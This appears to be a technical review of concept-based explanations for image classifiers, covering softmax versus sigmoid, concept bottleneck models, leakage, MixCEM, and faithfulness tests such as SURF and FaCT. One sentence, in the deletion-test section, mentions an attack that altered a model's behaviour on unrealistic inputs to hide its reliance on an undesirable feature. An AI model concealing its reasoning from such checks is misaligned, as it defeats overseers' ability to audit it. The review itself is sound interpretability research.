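A network usually produces one raw score z per concept, and the function that turns these scores into probabilities already contains an assumption. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so one concept's probability can rise only if another's falls. With scores of 3 for "striped", 3 for "four-legged" and −3 for "feathered", softmax gives 49.9%, 49.9% and 0.1%. Adding "hoofed" with a score of 3 lowers the first two to 33% each, although the photograph has not changed. The sigmoid (logistic) function converts each score separately, so it gives these three concepts 95%, 95% and 5% whether or not "hoofed" is on the list.

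Softmax is suitable when exactly one of the options must be true. In *Survival Concept-Based Learning Models*, Kirpichenko, Utkin and colleagues (2025) predict the time until an event with a model that applies a separate softmax to each concept's possible values, so the probabilities sum to 1 within each concept, not across concepts.

Separate sigmoids allow stripes and hooves to occur together but don't give the probability that they do. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the concepts are independent given the image, which is a weaker assumption than independence across all photographs. The assumption matters when it is unclear whether a photograph shows both concepts. If it clearly shows both, each probability is close to 1, and so is their product.

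*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives an example in which three in four people with earrings wear a necklace, but only one in four people without earrings does. Suppose half of the people wear earrings, and a scarf hides the ears and neck in a portrait. The chance that the person wears both is then 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%, but multiplying the separate chances, which are 50% each, gives 25%.

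### Counting the same evidence twice

Independence errors can be much larger when several detectors provide evidence for the same thing. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one factor per detector:

odds after = odds before × factor₁ × factor₂

A detector's factor is its firing rate when the concept is present divided by its firing rate when the concept is absent. Suppose stripes occur in 1% of photographs, so the odds are 1 to 99, and two detectors with a factor of 10 both fire. Multiplying the odds by both factors gives 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%. But if the second detector copies the first, it adds no evidence, so the odds should be 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

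Most real detectors are somewhere in between. Suppose each fires on 90% of striped photographs and 9% of the others, but fences tend to set off both. If the second detector fires on half of the unstriped photographs that set off the first, and still on 90% of the striped ones, it multiplies the odds of stripes by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 instead of 10. When both fire, the probability of stripes is then about 15%. Counting joint firings, as Dalal and colleagues did, avoids assuming independence, but 16 detectors have 65,536 possible firing patterns.

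### Scoring expert rules with FLUENT

Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, present FLUENT, a method that explains an image by selecting one of several rules written by experts. Their bee benchmark has four concepts and three rules:

- Bumble bee: a fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs.
- Green metallic sweat bee: a green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, no fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs.
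- Hairy leg bee: a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs.

FLUENT takes a pretrained image network, called the backbone, and trains a classifier for the label and a yes-or-no predictor for each concept. It then counts their errors on labelled images in a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true state led to each prediction. The training data also supply a prior for each concept, which is its base rate. The score of a rule is

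P(predicted label, given the rule's class) × Σ Π P(predicted state, given true state) × P(true state)

The product runs over the concepts that the rule mentions. The sum runs over all combinations of true states that satisfy the rule, since a rule can contain alternatives such as "A or B". FLUENT divides each score by the total for all rules, selects the rule with the largest share, and displays that share as a confidence.

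The underlying model makes five assumptions:

- Before the rules are taken into account, each concept occurs independently of the others.
- Each concept prediction depends only on whether that concept is present.
- The predicted label depends only on the true class.
- The true concepts determine which rule holds.
- The rule determines the class.

Exactly one rule must hold for every image, so the confidences would add up to 100% even for a photograph of a wasp. The second and third assumptions, which are about independence, are doubtful because all the predictors share a backbone. A blurred photograph could mislead several of them at once, and the score would count one mistake as several pieces of evidence. Mirhaji and colleagues call these two assumptions approximations.

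The first assumption is clearly false for the bees. The three groups are about equally common in the training data, so "fuzzy body" has a prior of about 2/3 and each of the other concepts about 1/3. If the concepts were independent, only 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2.5%, of bees would fit the sweat bee's rule, but a third of the bees in the benchmark fit it.

Even if all five assumptions held, the confidence scores would not be posterior probabilities, which take all the predictions into account. Mirhaji and colleagues explain that each score uses only the predictions for the concepts in its rule, two for the bumble bee and four for the sweat bee. Each further prediction multiplies the score by another number below 1, which can favour shorter rules.

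Suppose the label classifier and every concept predictor are each right 95% of the time, and the classifier's errors are split equally between the other two groups. The classifier labels one photograph "sweat bee", and the concept predictors detect a green head but no fuzz, dense hair or pollen. The table shows how the probabilities depend on the calculation.

| Calculation | Sweat bee | Bumble bee | Hairy leg bee |
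|---|---|---|---|
| FLUENT's confidence | 65.0% | 34.1% | 0.9% |
| All four predictions, independent priors | 89.1% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| All four predictions, actual combinations of concepts | 99.9% | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

FLUENT's confidence in "bumble bee" is too high because the bumble bee rule doesn't mention green heads, so the green head doesn't count against it. Using all four predictions corrects this. The last row also replaces the independent priors with the combinations in the benchmark, where bumble bees never have green heads.

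### What FLUENT found with 12 backbones

The other benchmark uses artificial images with 16 concepts, three classes and two rules per class. The table shows five of the 12 backbones. "Rule" is how often FLUENT selected the correct rule, and "rule's label" is how often the selected rule belonged to the correct class. For bees the two figures are equal, since each group has one rule.

| Backbone | Artificial: classifier | Artificial: rule | Artificial: rule's label | Bees: classifier | Bees: rule |
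|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 39.0% | 69.7% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, not fine-tuned | 94.7% | 54.0% | 94.0% | 63.3% | 43.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-22k) | 99.0% | 94.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

Across all 12, rule accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 96.7% on the artificial images and from 43.8% to 98.2% on the bees. Combining the evidence helped most when the classifier was weak. On the artificial images, the rule was 27 to 46 percentage points more accurate than the classifier for three ResNet backbones. On the bees, it was less accurate than the classifier for every backbone, by 1.5 to 21.8 points.

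The bee results may be unreliable. Nobody checked which concepts were visible in each photograph, so every sweat bee counts as carrying pollen. All 600 test photographs were also used to estimate the classifier's error rates.

The confidences are not calibrated on the bees either. Average confidence exceeded rule accuracy by 8 to 20 points for ten of the 12 backbones. On the artificial images, the two differed by at most 7 points for all but one backbone. The difference between the datasets may be partly because every rule for the artificial images mentions eight concepts, so no rule gains from being shorter. Another possible reason is that the bee predictors' error rates came from curated pictures, while the test used field photographs.

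### Models that must go through the concepts

FLUENT adds its rules to a classifier that works without them, and the rules may or may not match the classifier's own reasoning. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts the concepts and then computes the label from these predictions alone. A user can therefore correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the label changes.

Such a model can pass on its uncertainty in two ways. A soft model feeds the concept probabilities directly into the label predictor, which treats a 50% chance of stripes much like half an amount of stripes. A hard model gives the label predictor only zeros and ones, and averages its answers over the possible combinations:

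P(label, given image) = Σ P(label, given concepts) × P(concepts, given image)

For the animal that is either a zebra or a lion, suppose the label predictor answers "zebra" exactly when both stripes and hooves are present. The probability of "zebra", averaged over the concept combinations, should be 50%, but a model that multiplies the two concept probabilities, 50% each, gets 25%. With 112 concepts, as in a common version of the CUB bird data, there are about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so models usually average over a random sample of them.

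Park replaces independence with a weaker assumption, that concepts are independent within each of the model's hidden classes. Each class stands for a typical combination of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body". Concepts become dependent when the model is unsure which class applies. For example, if a user confirms that a portrait shows earrings, the "dressed-up" class becomes more probable, which raises the probability of a necklace.

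On CUB, this raised the accuracy for single concepts only slightly, from 95.2% in the hard model to 96.1%, but the probability given to the full correct combination was typically several million times higher. This gain is easier to achieve on CUB because the usual preparation of the dataset gives all birds of a species the same concept labels. Corrections also became more useful. After five corrections, the model identified the species in 96.9% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the hard model that assumed independence.

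A single probability also can't show why a model is unsure. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses several predictors, five by default, for each concept and gives the range of their predictions, along with a separate estimate of how ambiguous the input is. A wide range suggests a gap in what the model has learned. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares the predicted concepts with a typical profile of each class and returns every label whose profile is close enough. Unlike FLUENT, it can return an empty set of labels for an unfamiliar image.

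### When a concept score contains the label

In a soft model, a concept's score can carry information unrelated to the concept, a problem called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with a label that is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present. The more weight training gave to the label relative to the concepts, the more the first concept's score also depended on the second concept and the label.

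Suppose the model gives the first concept these scores:

| First concept | Second concept | Label | Score for first concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | 1 | 0.4 |
| Present | Absent or present | 1 | 0.9 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the score identifies the first concept perfectly, and a threshold of 0.25 identifies the label perfectly, which the first concept alone can't do. The concept is never present when the model gives a score of 0.4, so that score is not a real probability. Platt scaling wouldn't remove the leakage, because a label predictor could still distinguish the two lower scores.

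Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as the share of the uncertainty about the label that the score removes, minus the share that the true concept removes. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the score in the table removes all the uncertainty and the true concept removes 38%, so the leakage is 62%.

A model can have this problem and still be accurate. Two of their models, trained on the same artificial data, each predicted both concepts and labels with about 99% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still reached the best label accuracy possible for its type of label predictor, but the other fell 30 points short. A leakage score near zero can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one architecture scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its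 concepts.

A hard model can't leak in this way, but it can do badly when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is then necessary. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3% and recognised the concepts almost as well. The leaky model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised wrong labels when all the true concepts were supplied.

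Espinosa Zarlenga also found that the two models had about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species in common. This doesn't show that the named concepts explain the leaky model's answers equally well, since 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. The difference of 26 points suggests that the unnamed values often determine the label. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and be much less accurate.

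### MixCEM and unfamiliar images

Leakage does more harm when images differ from those the model was trained on. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's probability. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry extra information about the label. If a user corrects the probability of "striped" to 1, the model uses the "present" vector, but noise in the photograph distorts that vector too. Correcting every concept's probability therefore doesn't remove the distortion.

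Their alternative, MixCEM, builds each vector from a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent part

Here p is the concept's predicted probability and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. The image-dependent part disappears at p = 0.5, keeps 12% of its strength at 0.7, and keeps 92% at 0.99. An overconfident predictor that gave 0.99 instead of 0.7 would keep almost eight times as much of the image-dependent part, so the researchers calibrate the concept probabilities with Platt scaling after training.

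On ordinary images, MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model. With a quarter of the bird concepts, both identified about 74% of the birds, compared with 56% for a standard soft bottleneck. To test the models on unfamiliar images, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random black and white pixels. On these images, correcting concepts helped MixCEM much more than it helped other models that allow leakage, and in most tests MixCEM roughly matched or beat a classifier given only the corrected concepts.

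Without corrections, MixCEM was still fragile. With noise in 5% of the pixels, its accuracy on the incomplete bird data was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. In another test, where the background predicted the species during training but not afterwards, MixCEM again did better than other leaky models. However, a probabilistic bottleneck did better than MixCEM when the set of concepts was complete and no corrections were made.

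The method assumes that unfamiliar images make the concept predictions uncertain. This was true on average for the noisy bird photographs, but a network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, in which case the image-dependent part is kept. Corrections can help only if a person can still recognise the concept. Even then, MixCEM did not always regain its usual accuracy when the list of concepts was incomplete.

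## Do concept scores reproduce what the model does?

A set of concept scores is faithful to the extent that it matches the model's computation. Researchers usually test this by deleting concepts in order of importance and watching the output change, or by computing an output from the concept scores alone and comparing it with the model's. Poor explanations can pass either test. Deletion can create activations that no real photograph would produce, and a flexible surrogate can reproduce the model's output from meaningless concepts.

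### Deleting the most important concepts first

In a deletion test, a faster fall in the logit or accuracy counts as better, but removing almost anything harms a network, so the test needs a control. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a control for a model that classifies CUB bird photographs with 76.5% accuracy. Removing the three concepts that contribute most to each prediction lowers accuracy to 7.6%. Removing three random concepts with a positive contribution lowers it to 27.2%, so only about 20 points of the 69-point drop depend on the ranking. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this kind of difference as the score itself and calls it lift.

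Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). Their first reason is that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others. Existing tests paint pixels grey, replace them with plausible content, set weights to zero (as Graziani and colleagues did) or set concept coefficients to zero (as in CRAFT).

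The choice of baseline can change the ranking of concepts as well as the size of each effect, even in a linear model. Suppose a logit is the sum of the amounts of "striped" and "grass". These amounts are 5 and 3 in one photograph, and 4 and 0.5 in the average photograph. Replacing each amount with zero gives effects of 5 for stripes and 3 for grass. Replacing it with the average gives 1 and 2.5, so grass ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deleting pixels from over 2,000 photographs. This ranking of methods also depended heavily on whether noise, a constant or a local average replaced the deleted pixels. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists other baselines for activations, such as the value from a contrasting input or the constant that harms the model's performance least.

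Kumar and Ahuja's second reason is that deletion can take the network outside the range of real data, where its behaviour may be unrelated to how it normally works. Suppose every real photograph contains at least as much "striped" (s) as "grass" (g), and the zebra logit is

s − 3 × max(0, g − s)

On real photographs the second term is always zero, so the logit is s. For a photograph with s = 4 and g = 2, deleting the stripes lowers the logit from 4 to −6. Six points of this ten-point drop come from a mechanism that never operates on real photographs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such mechanisms "hidden pathways". Researchers disagree about how often they matter in practice, according to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). Someone can also create them on purpose. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack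 that changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several attempts to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with the important parts removed. ROAD instead fills in the missing parts, because the shape of a deleted region can reveal the class. Retraining produces a different model, and the new model's accuracy shows how much information remains in the pictures, not what the original network used.

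A random control doesn't fully solve the problem either. The most important concepts often have the largest coefficients, so deleting them moves the activation further from its natural range than deleting random ones. Still, a ranking that does no better than a random one has failed, so deletion tests seem more useful than Kumar and Ahuja allow.

### Computing the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation completely faithful if a surrogate can reproduce the model's output from it for every input. They examine two earlier tests of this kind. Both rebuild the activation from the concept amounts, then apply the network's original last layer. ICE, a method based on non-negative factorization, rebuilds the activation with the factorization itself, while ConceptSHAP, by Yeh and colleagues, trains a small network to do it. Completeness is based on the network's accuracy when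 it uses the rebuilt activation.

They have three objections:

- A surrogate should be as simple as possible, since it represents the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the output.
- It should use the importance scores. Neither test does, so the scores could be completely wrong without affecting the result.
- It should be judged on all classes, not only on the correct or predicted one.

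Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), has no parameters to train. For each class, it multiplies the amount pₖ of each concept by the concept's importance αₖ and adds up the results:

predicted logit = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + …

This has the same form as the network's last layer. In the two-unit example, the logit 2a₁ + a₂ has the weight vector (2, 1), whose length is about 2.24. The activation (5, 2) has a value of about 5.37 along that direction, and 2.24 × 5.37 ≈ 12, which is the logit. The class's weight vector is therefore a concept vector whose importance is its length.

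SURF measures the mean absolute error (MAE) of the logits over all classes and the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) between the model's class probabilities and the surrogate's. Here, EMD is the share of probability that would have to move to another class to make the two distributions equal. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because neither is sufficient alone. Adding 3 to every logit produces an MAE of 3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A surrogate that reproduces a very confident prediction can have a low EMD even if most of the other logits are wrong.

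### Random concepts must score worse

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja compared the tests on artificial explanations. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. The perfect explanation gives each class one concept, which is that class's weight vector. The second explanation keeps these vectors but replaces their importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. In the third, both the vectors and the importances are random. Each cell shows how often the surrogate and the model chose the same class, followed by the EMD.

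| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's test can't detect random importances because it never uses the importances. ConceptSHAP's test gives random concepts a far higher score than perfect ones, although its logits for the random concepts are off by 168 on average. The trained part of ConceptSHAP's surrogate has about a million parameters, enough to recover the class from arbitrary directions. Its failure on the perfect explanation is probably due to poor training, because with 101 classes and 2,048 units it should be able to reproduce the logits exactly. The experiment shows that a trained surrogate's score can depend on how well the training went, but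 it doesn't prove that every trained surrogate would fail the check.

SURF passes, but the perfect explanation was sure to get a perfect score because it has exactly the form that SURF assumes. That explanation is also useless to a reader because it explains the label "zebra" by a single "zebra" direction with an importance of, say, 2.24, and doesn't mention stripes.

### How seven methods ranked

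Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per output. CDISCO is the singular-value method of Graziani and colleagues. MCD represents each concept by several directions, and HU-MCD is Grobrügge and colleagues' version, which learns from image segments. The table covers the 101-class task and a second task, in which a network predicts facial attributes such as whether a person wears glasses. Rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ordering of the classes matches the model's.

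| Method | MAE | EMD | Same top class | Rank correlation | Faces: attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 | 81.9% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 | – |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 | 96.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 | 76.1% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 | 19.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 | 51.0% |
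| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 50.7% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best one puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other image classifiers, with an EMD of 0.567 on VGG11 and 0.226 on InceptionV3, but MCD did better on faces. In a third task, estimating age from a photograph, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the model by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. The model's own average error was 5.14 years.

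Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. First, most methods learn a class's concepts only from photographs of that class, but the zebra concepts, for example, must also produce the right zebra logit for a photograph of a piano. Second, most methods don't try to reproduce the logits. MCD and HU-MCD can reproduce them exactly, but only by including a remainder that no reader could interpret, and SURF leaves this remainder out.

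A third reason is that some importance scores were never meant to be weights. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance, so an index of 0.6 doesn't mean that the logit rises by 0.6 per unit of the concept. CRAFT's EMD of 0.878 is almost the same as for random concepts, yet its surrogate picks the model's top class for nine photographs in ten. This can happen when the surrogate gives the highest logit to the right class but its logits are too close together. With two classes, logits of 6 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.8%, while logits of 0.6 and 0 give it 65%.

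CRAFT's 19.6% on faces is far worse than guessing, perhaps because its concept amounts and Sobol indices can't be negative, so its surrogate would rarely produce the negative logit that means an attribute is absent. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances from the network's weights, which are in the right units. A poor SURF score shows that the importances don't work as weights, but a Sobol index with a poor score can still be a correct share of variance.

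The low rank correlations may partly reflect the network's training, which used label smoothing. Label smoothing pushes the logits of all wrong classes towards the same value, so much of their order may be arbitrary. A common scale factor can't explain the low correlations, because multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change their order.

Adding concepts didn't reliably reduce the error. For CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, the error barely fell or even rose, and for the autoencoder it fell at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although the HU-MCD paper had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test.

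SURF works only for the last hidden layer, after which the network is linear. Extending it to earlier layers is an open problem. A more flexible surrogate would have the difficulty described above. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that sufficiently flexible mappings can align any network with any algorithm.

### Tests for sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by its reconstruction error, or by how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* argues in its supplement that reconstruction error has no clear relation to prediction error. It accepts KL divergence and the related cross-entropy for comparing autoencoders, but not as absolute measures. This is slightly too strict for KL divergence, because the inequality that Bhusal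 and colleagues cite converts it into an upper bound on the EMD.

Two other tests also have problems. One masks features and measures accuracy, which makes it a deletion test. The other, the plausibility score, averages the similarity between each class's weight vector and the concept vector closest to it. It ignores all other concepts, and it isn't clear how a given similarity translates into an error in the output.

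Random controls raise further doubts about the usual tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features that occurred at very different frequencies. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all from among the most frequent, while the fourth recovered 43%.

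They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding some parts at or near random values. These versions scored about the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal editing, which tests whether changing a feature has a precise effect on the output (0.73 against 0.72). However, the controls were not entirely random. One kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, so the directions could change substantially during training. The results show that the tests are poor at detecting whether an autoencoder has learned its directions freely, but not that the learned directions are meaningless.

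### Random directions with convincing names

Random directions can also support accurate predictions in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which train a new classifier on an existing network's concept scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. As the number of random vectors grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Models with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random vectors.

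The two-unit layer shows why. Take the arbitrary directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the activation (5, 2) they give scores of 7 and 3, and the classifier can recover the logit 2a₁ + a₂ as

1.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 12

The weights 1.5 and 0.5 are correct for every activation. An analyst could name the two directions "striped" and "grass", report these weights as their importance, and get a SURF error of zero.

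Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if all activations in a larger layer lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random directions are enough to recover each activation exactly. If the activations lie on a curved surface of dimension m, the number of random directions needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of units. Scores on random directions can therefore retain most of the information even when there are far fewer scores than units.

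For this reason, Schmalwasser and colleagues instead define faithfulness as how well the concept scores match the true concepts in the photographs that the model has to classify. They say faithfulness can fail because of covariate shift, which occurs when the concept examples look different from these photographs, or because of systematic errors in labels from another AI model, for example one that reports a boat whenever it detects water.

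They tested both on Nicolson and colleagues' Elements data set, with 36 classes of shapes. They compared the classifier with a fixed rule that assigns the right class whenever all the concepts are right, to see whether it was compensating for bad concepts.

| Concept examples | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
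| Very different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect every time, even when the fixed rule did barely better than the 2.8% expected from guessing. Random label errors did little damage to the yes-or-no answers because no particular mistake was more common than the others, but such errors would still distort probabilities. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a well-fitted model gives a striped picture a 75% probability of stripes, not 100%.

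To detect covariate shift, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the activations of the concept examples from those of the task images. If its error rate is ε, their measure is

divergence ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

The divergence is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Measuring it requires no concept labels for the task images, and on Elements its correlation with the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9. It is better for comparing sets of examples than for predicting an error rate. In theory, the concept error is at most roughly the error on the concept examples plus half the divergence. When the divergence is 2, this limit is at least 100%, so it doesn't constrain the error.

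For labels from another model, they measure how often the labels are wrong and how strongly the errors correlate with the network's activations. Both measures require true labels for at least a sample. Grounding DINO was the best source of labels by the second measure, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but its concepts gave the worst result with the fixed rule. The bottleneck models also differed in other ways, which confounds the comparison, but such small differences in correlation are evidently a poor basis for choosing between labelling models.

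### FaCT: concepts inside the computation

A network that computes its output from the concepts does not need a separate surrogate. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds such a network by placing a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and passing on only the reconstructed activation, so the later layers receive nothing except the concepts.

The classifier is a B-cos network. Its layers have no constant terms, and each unit multiplies its usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine similarity between its weights w and the input a:

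output = |cos(w, a)|^(B−1) × (w · a)

For a given input, the first factor is a number, so the unit acts like an ordinary weighted sum with rescaled weights. The same is true of the whole chain of layers, so each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. For example, a "yellow" concept from an early layer contributed 4.3% of one school-bus logit. Each concept's activation is also an exact sum over the pixels, so a user can see what the concept responds to.

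The concepts are also shared between classes, which helps diagnose errors. When the model misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the logits for both classes. CRAFT finds concepts separately for each class, so it can't show this overlap directly.

FaCT lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy compared with the original B-cos networks, and it took at most 112 seconds to process 50,000 images, instead of 104. A larger drawback is that FaCT can't explain an ordinary network that is already in use. Users have to replace that network with a B-cos network and add the autoencoder, and the explanation then applies to the new model. A layer also has 8,192 or 16,384 unnamed concepts, and the 38 participants in a user study found some of them uninterpretable. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that faithful contributions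 don't guarantee interpretable concepts.

In deletion tests, the logit and the accuracy fell faster when the researchers removed concepts in order of FaCT's contributions than in order of plain gradients or Sobol indices. In earlier layers, much of this difference came from a few concepts that are active in every image, but FaCT still did better when these stayed in place. However, both competitors were weaker than they could have been. Plain gradients leave out the concepts' amounts, so gradient times input would have been a stronger competitor. The Sobol estimates used only 4 draws per image, compared with 32 in CRAFT, because with so many concepts, even 4 draws required more than 32,000 runs.

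A concept's contribution, even when exact, can differ from the effect of removing the concept. For example, suppose a B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (0.8, 0.6) receives two concepts in the amounts 5 and 2. The weighted sum is 5.2 and the cosine is 0.966, so the output is 5.02, made up of contributions of 3.86 and 1.16. Removing the second concept also lowers the cosine to 0.8, so the output falls to 3.2. This drop of 1.82 is larger than the concept's contribution of 1.16. Both numbers are correct, since the contribution is the concept's share of the original output and the drop is the effect of removing it.

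### What a high score says about the importance numbers

A good deletion result supports the order of the importance scores, but not their sizes, for the deletion method used. Because the test uses only the ranking, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give the same deletion curve as 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. An analyst therefore can't conclude from the curve that the first concept matters nearly twice as much as the second.

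A low SURF error supports the sizes of the scores taken together, but not each one separately. Suppose "striped" and "hoofed" always occur in equal amounts in a set of photographs, and the logit is twice that amount. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3 all reproduce the logit perfectly, so no surrogate test on those photographs can show which pair is right. Finding out requires photographs in which the amounts differ, or an ablation inside the network. Neither method shows that the direction named "striped" responds to stripes. Testing that requires labelled examples from the same kind of photographs that the network classifies.

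Which explanation is more faithful can also depend on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes each criterion by the comparisons it makes, how it assesses them and how it combines the results. It shows that three criteria each rank explanations differently from the other two. In Kumar and Ahuja's results for VGG11, ICE's surrogate matched the model's top class for 93.7% of the photographs and the sparse autoencoder's for 62.4%, but the autoencoder's had smaller errors in both logits and probabilities. ICE would be the better choice for predicting the label, and the autoencoder for predicting how the model scores all the classes.

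## When is a set of numbers an explanation?

A concept score can pass a deletion test and still leave a reader unable to work out what the network would do with a different photograph. Some critics therefore deny that scores explain anything by themselves. Their argument runs as follows:

1. From an explanation of an output, one can work out how the output would change if the concepts changed.
2. Two models can have identical importance scores and respond differently to the same change in the concepts.
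3. So nobody can work out the response from the scores alone, and the scores alone are not an explanation.

AND and OR have the same Shapley values and total Sobol indices, but removing one of two present concepts changes the output only under AND. Removing one concept at a time from a photograph that contains both can't distinguish AND from a function that outputs 1 when both concepts are present or both are absent, because either removal lowers the output from 1 to 0 under each function. Removing both concepts together does distinguish them, since the output is then 0 under AND and 1 under the other function.

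### Models that share their scores

These examples are not rare. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about scores with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

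Even with only one concept, two models can give it the same score but respond in opposite directions when it changes. Let u be the amount of the concept, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and compare the outputs u and 3u − 2u². Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so the concept scores 1 in both models. But if u increases slightly from 1, the first output rises and the second falls. A concept can also score 0 when the output is sensitive to it. The output 4u(1 − u) is 0 at both the baseline and the actual value, so the concept scores 0, but a small change in u near 1 changes the output by about four times as much.

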